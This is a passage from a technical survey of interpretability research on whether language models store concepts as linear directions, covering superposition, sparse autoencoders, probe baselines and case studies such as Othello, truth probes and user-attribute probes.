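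They tested three accounts of the storage by using each to replace tokens in the stored sequence. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended output, in percent:

| Assumed storage | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
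| Same directions at different sizes | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Lack of space is a plausible reason. Giving each of 30 symbols a separate direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, while the onion needs only 30. Linear probes failed on the 64-unit networks, and so did nonlinear probes that had to predict the whole sequence at once, but a probe designed around the scales was 98% accurate.

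The bottom row also shows that edits based on size worked even in the largest networks, which have separate directions for each position. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that a network stores information in the form the edit is based on.

### One direction, several directions or none

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah separates two claims that the linear representation hypothesis had combined. One is that every concept is one-dimensional. The other is that concepts behave linearly, meaning that the vectors of concepts that occur together add up, and a concept's vector gets longer when the concept is more strongly present. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, because researchers could adapt most interpretability methods to concepts with several dimensions.

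A circle of days contradicts only the claim that a concept occupies one dimension. The circle lies in a fixed plane, its vectors can be added to those for other concepts, and two linear probes can read it. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. The onion also adds vectors, but the length of each vector encodes a token's position instead of how strongly the token is present. A token's vector has the same direction whether the token comes second or third.

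| What the network stores | Where researchers found it | Is one direction enough? | Can several linear probes read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | No | Yes |
| Numbers | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes |
| Characters in a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Only approximately | Yes |
| Sequences of tokens | Small GRUs | No | No |

Lee and colleagues list circles, spirals and onions as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. All three contradict it if "direction" means a single line. A researcher can handle a circle by fitting more linear probes with better labels, but no choice of labels for the individual tokens would help with an onion.

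The onion appeared only in small recurrent networks on a task where they retrieve tokens in a fixed order, so it is limited evidence about language models. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar but did not test this. Lee and colleagues also cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B by Jack Merullo and others, who found linear maps for relations that are common in the training text, such as country to capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company to chief executive. Larger models might therefore store some relations nonlinearly, but as with the colours of Othello discs, failing to find a linear map is only weak evidence of this.

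## Why networks might store concepts as directions

Training scores a language model only on its final output, so it does not require the middle layers to store concepts in a form that can be read with a weighted sum. Yet linear probes have read the state of board squares, dates and the truth of statements from those layers, and two linear probes were enough to read the circle of weekdays.

### What the next layer can read in one step

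The simplest explanation is that a neuron computes ReLU(w·h + b), which is the score of a linear probe with negative values set to zero. A neuron in the next layer can therefore respond in one step to a concept stored along a direction, while the network would need extra steps to decode a more complicated pattern. Garg and colleagues quote this argument from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of small networks trained on artificial data.

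The Othello model fits this account well. Its later neurons need each disc's owner, which a weighted sum can read, and never need its colour, which would require a more complex calculation. Even the onion partly fits, because the recurrent network needs only the outermost token at each step, which is the easiest to read.

But this account does little to explain why a network would store a concept as a direction if the next layer doesn't need it. A network with many layers can also use one of them to unpack a concept stored in another form. Lee and colleagues call it largely speculative that networks tend to store concepts in ways that take little computation to retrieve.

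In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that transformers must store certain concepts as directions, not just that they tend to. Two steps in a transformer pass information on through a matrix alone. In one, attention heads copy information between tokens, and in the other, the final step, each possible next word gets a score. Their theorem covers any concept decoded through such a step. If the step computes w·h from an activation h and a fixed vector w, then two activations that give the same result can differ only at right angles to w. Everything relevant to the concept therefore lies along w, whatever the context.

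The proof is sound, but it assumes most of its conclusion, because it applies only to concepts that a weighted sum can already recover. It doesn't show how many of a model's concepts meet that condition.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, and replaced the usual output step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. An ordinary output step would have ruled out this gap, because it is itself a linear probe for the answer. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs. So a network can solve a task without making the answer linearly readable, if its design allows that.

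Saurez and colleagues also predict that a word's own activation gives the direction for its concept. The activation for "France" should point the same way as the relevant part of the activation for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, they compared the activations for class names with those for examples that only hinted at the class. The name was closer to its own examples than to those of other classes in 86% of attention heads for cartoon characters and 98% for animals. This is good evidence of shared structure, but a much weaker result than the exact match in direction that their theorem predicts.

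### Three versions of the hypothesis

The final step of a language model is easier to analyse because its formula is so simple. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write it as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the last layer's activation for the text x, and γ(y) is a fixed output vector for the word y. They distinguish three things that people mean by a linear representation:

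- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ by vectors that point the same way.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves others alone.

The formula connects them. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm leaves

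λ(x)·[γ(queen) − γ(king)].

If all such differences point along one direction g, then λ(x)·g determines which word of each pair is more likely, and g works as a linear probe for gender. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the logarithm by v·[γ(queen) − γ(king)]. To change gender but not language, v must have a positive dot product with the gender direction and be at right angles to the language direction. The vector used to edit a concept can therefore differ from the one used to read it, as it did for "cat" and "happy".

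Park and colleagues unite the two by changing how angles are measured, which training alone doesn't determine. Multiplying the first number in every output vector by 10 and dividing the first number in every activation by 10 leaves every dot product between an activation and an output vector unchanged, and so every prediction. But the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

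They propose choosing the measure so that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. If such concepts are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, one suitable choice is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. They call this a causal inner product. It turns the reading direction g into an editing direction, Cov(γ)⁻¹g.

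In tests on Llama-2-7B, 26 of 27 concepts each had a common direction that matched the differences between paired words far better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A direction computed only from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction did not. With the prompt "Long live the", adding increasing amounts of the gender vector moved "queen" from fourth to first among the predicted next words and pushed "king" out of the top five.

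### Right angles that come for free

Park and colleagues also found that most unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles under their inner product. This is weaker evidence, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular too. In d dimensions, their cosine similarity averages zero and typically differs from it by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. The inner product also makes the word vectors as close to perpendicular as possible.

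A follow-up study by Park and others reported right angles for animals and mammals. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied that study's transformation to meaningless categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same right angles. Output vectors from an untrained model showed them too. The directions for joy and sadness came out unrelated, although one would expect them to be opposite.

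The objection doesn't apply to the directions that word pairs share, which Park and colleagues compared with 100,000 random pairs. But their framework covers only concepts that a pair of single words can express, and it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy that way.

### Why training might line up the word pairs

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked why the pairs should share a direction. They modelled language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. The text so far determines some of these concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not its gender.

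Suppose the odds of female against male are the same in every text that leaves gender open. Then, for each of those texts, γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) must have the same dot product with the activation. The two differences can therefore differ from each other only in directions where those activations have no component.

Real text rarely has such constant odds, so their main result concerns texts that determine the concept. If a text determines gender, for example, the model should give words of the wrong gender a probability of zero. The output formula can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the paired words' vectors. In this kind of problem, gradient descent gradually turns that difference towards the direction that separates the two sets of activations by the widest margin. This direction depends on the activations, not the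 particular words, so the differences for all the pairs end up pointing the same way.

The proof treats one simplified part of training and holds the activations fixed. Jiang and colleagues add a result on how activations and output vectors come to align when both can change. Their simulations also produced linear structure under conditions the proof doesn't cover. They conclude that the structure comes from learning the probabilities, not from a particular architecture. But their model assumes the ordinary output formula, so the experiment with division modulo 97, which replaced that formula, doesn't contradict their conclusion.

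Lee and colleagues point out that both sets of proofs apply only to the last layer, where the formula holds. Experiments, however, usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and several of the known nonlinear cases come from the last layer. This may be partly because the last layer has to distinguish possible next words, which doesn't require keeping all the concepts that helped to choose between them. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch between the proofs and the experiments as an open problem.

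*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) extends the analysis beyond the last layer by solving exactly how simplified networks train on examples with two concepts, shape and colour. It proves that in very wide networks, the directional structure is weaker after a nonlinear step than before it. Whatever creates directions in the middle layers therefore has to overcome this weakening.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

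All of these explanations allow concepts to share dimensions. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the network needs three concepts. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the strengths of the concepts, from 0 to 1, the activation is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃. A probe that uses a₁ as its weights reads

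z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.5z₃.

The last two terms are interference. They do no harm if only one concept is present at a time, because the probes for the other two then give negative readings, which a ReLU removes. But if concept 1 has strength 0.6 and concept 2 has strength 1, the probe for concept 1 reads 0.1, which is less than the 0.4 it reads when concept 1 is present alone with strength 0.4.

If at most two concepts occur together, the activation still contains all three strengths. The directions divide the plane into three wedges, and the wedge reveals which concepts are present. For an activation (h₁, h₂), the strength of concept 1 is

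- h₁ + 0.58h₂ between a₁ and a₂,
- h₁ − 0.58h₂ between a₁ and a₃,
- 0 between a₂ and a₃.

A decoder that first checks the wedge gets the exact answer, but a linear probe can't because it has to use one formula everywhere. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation, which holds here, from linear accessibility, which means that a weighted sum of the activation's values recovers each concept.

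Superposition is useful when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. When concepts were often present, small networks with five concepts and two dimensions stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the drawback as interference that requires nonlinear filtering.

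### How many concepts fit

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions this takes. If bᵢ is the probe for concept i and aⱼ is the vector that stores concept j, the probe reads

Σⱼ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

Suppose that k concepts can be present at once and the total error must stay below ε in every combination. It is enough to keep each unwanted overlap bᵢ·aⱼ below ε/k. Random directions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so d has to grow roughly as k². It grows only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts, m. Ignoring constant factors, the results are:

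| How a decoder recovers the concepts | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| By any method | k log(m/k) are enough |
| By linear probes | At least (k²/log k) log(m/k); k² log m are enough |

A layer can therefore hold exponentially more linearly readable concepts than it has dimensions, but only if few are present at once. Adding an offset and a nonlinear cut-off to each probe barely changes this limit, so much the same limit applies when the next layer's neurons must read the concepts in one step.

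*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to a million concepts with 100 present at once. By this calculation, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096. The calculation sets the unknown constants to 1, so it illustrates the gap but doesn't establish the limit for any real model.

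The linear bound is also stricter than what researchers usually test, because it requires every concept to be readable in every combination. In practice, much of the interference cancels out. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 100 concepts at full strength typically produce interference of about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A probe that counts a concept as present when its reading is above 0.5 would then be wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 texts. But running probes for all million concepts on one text would produce about 700 false alarms alongside the 100 real concepts. Individual probes can therefore work well even if no set of linear probes could list everything the model represents.

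### Searching for directions without labels

A probe finds only the concept in its labels. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It turns an activation into a much longer list of components and then rebuilds the activation from them:

u = ReLU(Eh + e), h ≈ Du + c.

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets e and c to make the rebuilt activation accurate while keeping most of the components of u at zero. Each column of D is a candidate concept direction. The researcher still has to work out what each component responds to, and there may be no component for the concept of interest.

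If these components match the model's own concepts, a classifier built on them should need less data than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 components whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied to the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

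Kantamneni and colleagues used a separate set of examples to choose the method for each task, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Reporting the best test score from many autoencoders would have favoured them unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when autoencoder probes were excluded. Including them also gave no average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes.

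Under two other conditions, they compared a single autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe gave no meaningful improvement when some training labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test text differed in kind from the training text. In one task, probes learned to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and were then tested on another language. The autoencoder probe's eight components included one for mentions of living rooms but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant component raised the AUROC on the new text by just 0.024.

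These results are little evidence against concept directions, since ordinary linear probes depend on them too. They do count against the claim that current autoencoders have found the directions the model uses. The comparison also favors probes, because every task came with labels. An autoencoder might still be more useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

### New combinations of concepts

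Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that neither method's success on familiar text shows that it can handle superposition. The three concepts in two dimensions illustrate the problem for probes. Suppose a probe must detect whether concept 1 is stronger than 0.5, and its training examples contain concepts 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3.

A probe that computes h₁ + 0.58h₂ classifies all of these examples correctly. It outputs z₁ when concepts 1 and 2 are present. When concepts 2 and 3 are present, it outputs −z₃, which is never above 0.5. But on the missing combination, concepts 1 and 3, it outputs z₁ − z₃. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.3, so the probe misses concept 1. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe detects concept 1 in only a quarter of the cases where it should.

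A held-out test set with the same combinations as the training set would not reveal this, and more examples of the same kind would not help.

In simulations with 50 to 10,000 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared probes and autoencoders with an older approach, sparse coding. An autoencoder applies the same encoder to every activation, whereas sparse coding runs a new search for each activation to find a small set of concepts that adds up to it. Sparse coding classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly when it was given the true directions, regardless of the number of concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it scored 92% against 83% for a linear probe with up to 500 concepts, but did worse than the probe with more than 500.

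The autoencoders did not consistently outperform the probe. Replacing their encoders with sparse coding while keeping the directions they had learned barely helped, because many of those directions were wrong.

There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, the plain probe 95.6% and the autoencoder 94.6%. None of these tasks tested a combination of concepts left out of training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public language benchmark that does. It is therefore unknown how often real probes fail this way. The truth probes trained on numbers also worked on Spanish words, so a change of subject does not always make a probe fail.

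### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025. Many of the recent papers cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing it. Lee and colleagues object that a result for one concept or layer can't support a method applied to another. Even results for concepts with the same name may not transfer, since "gender" means pairs such as "king" and "queen" in one study and assumptions about nurses in another.

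*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites linear probes, steering along single directions and sparse autoencoders as support for the weak form of the hypothesis. All three methods look for directions, so their success can't rule out a better-fitting nonlinear description.

Besides naming the network, layer, concept and data, Lee and colleagues would have each claim state a condition that can fail. A concept with values y(x) is linearly represented if some W and b satisfy

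E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε.

Here ℓ measures the error on one input, E averages it over the chosen data, and ε is the largest average error allowed. Claims about use require that a specified intervention produce the matching change in the output.

This is a clear improvement, but a researcher could still choose ε after seeing the score, and a network with random weights might also meet the condition. Fixing ε in advance and adding an untrained-network baseline would address these problems.

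Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. For example, the activation (2, 1) and the probe weights (1.5, −1) give a score of 2 before any offset. If we double the first number of every activation, this activation becomes (4, 1), and the first weight must halve to 0.75 to keep the score the same. But a vector that we add to activations must have its first number doubled too, so (1, 0) becomes (2, 0). To use probe weights as a vector to add, we must therefore also choose how to measure lengths and angles, for example with Park and colleagues' inner product.

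Yao and colleagues want each claim to specify which such changes of coordinates should leave it true. The answer varies across parts of the network. Attention heads compare two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and stretching one set while shrinking the other leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Angles among the queries alone therefore mean nothing, but this rescaling doesn't affect angles in the residual stream.

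In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) think the usual formula, a plain sum of concept vectors, leaves out too much, because it gives "2, 1, 7" and "2, 7, 1" the same sum. A separate concept for every combination of number and position would distinguish the two, but would lose the connection between 7s in different positions. They instead give each item a vector f and each position or grammatical role a vector r, and add up the products f rᵀ. The tensor product probes on the Othello model used a similar idea for squares and colours.

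Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for over 90% of the variation in the activations of three models that turn text into vectors, and over 60% in three language models. Linear probes computed from the fitted formula performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way. So we should also expect linear probes to succeed when activations have more structure than a plain sum. However, the sentences all followed one template, and Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves.

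In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a plain sum of a few vectors from a fixed list of "atomic" concepts, and they derive predictions from this assumption. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any shorter list that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many concepts for at least one input. Under further conditions, sparse autoencoders should recover more of the list as they get larger, starting with the most common concepts.

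Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 components on two large text-embedding models. About 70% of the components found at size 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of components matched, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. These results go against the usual view that autoencoder components are unstable and split into narrower ones as the autoencoder grows.

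The theory predicts only that "many" components will match, so a somewhat lower figure would not clearly have contradicted it. It also makes the more specific prediction that a broad concept that has split into narrower ones will return once the autoencoder is large enough to hold both the broad and narrow concepts. In tests on word prefixes, geography and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest autoencoder sizes, and some broad concepts disappeared and then returned.

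## What a high probe score proves

A linear probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing, or on a concept that simple features of the input predict. In two studies from October 2026, Kutluozen and colleagues examine how much a probe can read from random layers, and Garg measures how much of a probe's score those simple features can match.

### Why a wide random layer is enough

Suppose each number in a layer is a random feature: a function ψ(x) of the input, such as the cosine of a randomly weighted sum, that no training has adjusted. For almost any smooth quantity z(x), there are weights β that make z an average over every feature the random draw could produce:

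z(x) = E[β(ψ) ψ(x)].

A layer of width d contains only d of these features. But they are a random sample, so a probe that gives each one the weight β(ψ)/d gets roughly the right average, much as a poll of 1,000 people gives roughly the opinion of a country. If no feature is larger than K and β² averages at most B², the expected squared error is at most

K²B²/d.

Doubling the width halves this limit. Quantities that change abruptly from one input to the next need larger weights, and therefore a wider layer.

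The argument proves that good weights exist, but not that a probe can find them from a few labelled examples. It also doesn't establish how wide a real layer must be, so Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation. Each input was a point in a square. They used fixed random cosines to turn its two coordinates into 256 numbers, then passed these through a small network. In untrained networks, the probe's R² for the coordinates rose smoothly with width and was close to 1 at a width of about 100. This is an easy case, because only two numbers determine each input.

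### A flat sheet or a curved one

Kutluozen and colleagues also trained networks to output the coordinates. In one trained network of width 1,024, the activations for the whole square lay on a flat sheet. In an untrained network of the same width, the sheet bent like a saddle. The probe ignored the directions in which the sheet bent, and it had an R² of 1 on both networks.

They call a network a linear world model of some concepts z if its activations are little more than a weighted sum of those concepts:

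h = Wz + μ + ε,

where μ is constant and the remainder ε varies little compared with Wz. This is much stricter than any sense of "world model" in the debate about Othello.

The main test reverses the probe by predicting the activations from the concepts and measuring the share of variation the concepts account for. Suppose a layer has 12 numbers that each store a different concept and 756 unrelated numbers that vary just as much. A probe can read all 12 concepts perfectly, yet they account for only 12/768, or 1.6%, of the variation.

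Another test locates the concepts among the main directions of variation. It takes the leading directions, as many as there are concepts, rescales them to vary equally, and repeats the reverse prediction on those alone. The last test is transfer to a different kind of input. In the simulation, this meant fitting the probe near the centre of the square and testing it further out. These are the R² values at width 1,024:

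| Network | Ordinary probe | Reverse prediction | Main directions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.79 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The reverse test separates the networks most clearly, while the untrained network does fairly well on the other two. Reading a coordinate from a direction with little variation takes a large output weight, so penalising large weights favours networks that represent the coordinates along directions with a lot of variation. Without the penalty, a network can solve the task perfectly even if a fifth of its variation comes from something other than the coordinates.

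### Object positions in DINOv3

For a realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one set in the Wild West. Each scene contained four people and two animals, whose positions took 12 numbers to describe. They probed a smaller member of the DINOv3 family of image encoders, which summarises each picture in 768 numbers:

| Test | DINOv3 | Untrained network |
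|---|---|---|
| R², positions from activations | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| R², activations from positions | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| R², 12 main directions from positions | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation, probe tested on the same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, probe tested on the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The last two rows use averages over patches of the picture instead of the summary vector.

Positions account for only 18% of the variation in the activations, even though the probe predicts them with an R² of 0.88. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because twelve numbers can account for at most the variation along the 12 main directions, which was 61% of the total for the underwater scenes. In those scenes, positions accounted for 35% of that maximum in DINOv3 and 5% in the untrained network. DINOv3 therefore seems to lie between a linear world model and a random network.

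The untrained baseline in the top row is too low. Kutluozen and colleagues used the same ridge penalty for both networks, but the untrained network's activations vary much less, so the penalty restricted its probe more. When they tuned the penalty for each network, the untrained network's score doubled to 0.66, while DINOv3's rose only to 0.91.

A linear probe on the raw pixels of pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than the probes on either network. Each object moves only within its own lane, so the colours of particular pixels probably reveal where it is. The high score on DINOv3 is therefore not evidence that the network had to work out the positions.

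The transfer result is better evidence of learning. Both networks did worse on the other style, but the difference between them stayed at about 0.4. But CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, transferred hardly better than its untrained version, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.31.

An untrained network can also outscore a trained one on the reverse test. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple pictures of single objects, the untrained version of DINOv3 scored 0.67 and the trained one 0.11. Position, size and colour account for most of the pixel variation in these pictures, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well. When the researchers described cyclic factors, such as hue, by plain numbers instead of sines and cosines, the trained network scored 0.075 higher than the untrained one. The comparison therefore applies only to one list of concepts, described in one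 way.

A low reverse score is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, because the test measures how much of the layer's variation the concept accounts for. A rare concept varies little across a collection of inputs, so it can score low even if the network depends on it heavily. Concepts in superposition may also each account for little of the variation. The score can also be low when a network stores a concept along a curve. For example, a network that stores the days of the week on a perfect circle would score poorly if the researcher numbered the days from 0 to 6.

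It is also useful for a general-purpose encoder to represent more than the 12 numbers a researcher chooses. Within the DINOv3 family, the positions were easier to read from larger models but accounted for a smaller share of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues expect, but did not check, that if a network fails these tests, edits along a probe's direction will work on familiar inputs but get worse on new combinations.

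### The floor, the ceiling and the share between them

Garg leaves the shape of the activations aside and compares the probe with what the input already offers. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple features can reach without the network. The ceiling is the best score that the complete input allows. The probe's score then becomes

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

the share of the gap that it recovers. A U of 0 means that the probe did no better than the simple features, and 1 means that it recovered everything available.

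Garg tried this on scGPT, a network trained on the activity of genes in single cells. The probe predicted how precisely the data pin down each gene's activity, which depends partly on how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell. On one dataset the R² was 0.81, the floor from sequencing alone was 0.60 and the ceiling was 0.97, so

U = (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) ≈ 0.57.

On another, the R² was 0.57, but the floor was 0.13 and the ceiling was again 0.97, so U was 0.52. The network recovered a similar share of the gap between floor and ceiling in both cases, although the raw scores were very different.

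A falling score can mislead in the same way. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the test data changed, the probe's R² for the total weight of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information, not because the network had got worse at representing that total. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82.

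### Three floors for the Othello board

The list of moves determines the Othello board, so the ceiling there is exactly 1. For the floor, Garg used three sets of features, each adding to the one before, and none of them turned over any discs:

| Features | Floor, black or white | U, linear probe | Floor, "mine" or "yours" | U, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
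| Also how the square relates to the latest moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

All the labels include "empty". The linear probe for colour was 74% accurate, which beats the simplest floor but not the one based on who placed each disc:

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

The probe for "mine" and "yours" had an almost identical floor and recovered 92% of the gap above it. That gap is the effect of flipping discs.

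The U of −0.30 overstates the colour probe's failure because Garg allowed nonlinear methods when computing the floor. Unlike a linear probe, these can combine a disc's owner with whose turn it is. With only linear methods, the floor fell to 0.76 and U rose to −0.07. The conclusion still holds, because adding the activations to the simple features changed a linear probe's accuracy by −0.001 for colour and by +0.18 for "mine" and "yours".

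Garg's nonlinear probe for colour recovered only 45% of the gap, but it was trained on far fewer positions than the original. Li and colleagues reported 98.3% accuracy, which would correspond to recovering about 91% of the gap.

### Spelling as a rival to the map

For language models, the floor came from the text alone. Garg set the ceiling to 1, because nobody knows how well the full input could predict a place or a date. With the names from Gurnee and Tegmark's study, the features were counts of every run of two to four characters. The table gives R² for Llama-2:

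| Collection | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

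Spelling predicts the location of places around the world surprisingly well, perhaps because names reflect the local language, but the probes still recover about three quarters of what spelling leaves unexplained. In New York, by contrast, many of the names contain a borough or a number, and the 70B model's score lies within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). The original study suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, but they may just be better at using boroughs and numbers.

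### Truth and user attributes

Garg used only short runs of words and characters to predict whether statements were true, and was 97% to 99% accurate within Marks and Tegmark's collections of number comparisons. For example, a statement that begins with a large number and ends with a small one is usually true if it contains "larger". A high probe score within those collections is therefore very weak evidence that a model represents truth.

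Testing a probe on another subject removes this advantage. When Garg fitted the floor to number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, its accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing. The published probes had reached 97% on the same test, so U was 0.94. The floor also scored at chance when trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated translations, where the probes scored 96% and 99%. These results rule out shared wording as the explanation, but not a feature for familiar or plausible statements, which depends on knowledge that the floor lacks.

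The wording was sometimes misleading. A floor fitted to "larger" statements got every "smaller" statement wrong, because the same cue now indicated the opposite answer. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got only 7% right. U isn't meaningful in such a case, so Garg compared the raw scores.

The user-attribute probes fared worst. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes on a Llama-2 chat model as evidence that it has a "user model", an internal picture of the person it is talking to. Language models had played the users in the conversations. Garg compared the published accuracies with a classifier that used only the text:

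| Attribute | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The floor was about as high when Garg kept only the user's side of the conversation. The role-players were supposed to display these attributes, and evidently made them obvious. Part of the cue was the role-player's own style, since the floor's accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90% when Garg fitted it to conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by Llama-2. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model. A fair test would need conversations where the attribute isn't obvious from the words.

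Claims about inner states face the same problem. Barenholtz found that averages of fixed word vectors could be used to separate descriptions of pain from closely matched sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. They could also be used to identify 12 emotions in stories that avoid naming them, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A story about grief that leaves out the word "grief" can still contain other words associated with it.

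### How far the choice of floor decides the verdict

In predicting the year historical figures died, Llama-2-7B recovers 46% of the gap above Garg's spelling floor. That share falls to about 10% if the floor is instead Barenholtz's Wikipedia article vectors, which predicted the year almost as well as the model did. The two studies used somewhat different selections of names, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

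The two baselines test different claims. Spelling contains no knowledge of the world, so a score above the spelling baseline shows that the network supplied some. The article vectors already reflect which people and places belong together. A network that only matches their score may still encode a great deal of knowledge, but the score is no evidence that it encodes more than fixed associations can hold.

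A baseline can also be too strong. One that is given each place's true country predicts location better than every Llama-2 probe, but working out the country is part of what the network had to do. In the extreme case, a baseline for Othello could include a program that flips the discs, which would score a perfect 1 and make the baseline impossible to beat.

Garg therefore recommends choosing the floor before looking at the scores, and reporting several floors that build on one another. This seems right, since it lets readers see at which floor a claim stops holding. For "mine" and "yours", U barely changes across the three floors, while for colour it changes sign. U is less useful when the floor is near the ceiling. With a gap of only 0.03, a one-point difference in accuracy changes U by a third, so for user attributes the raw scores are easier to interpret.

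### Probes that read a direction the network ignores

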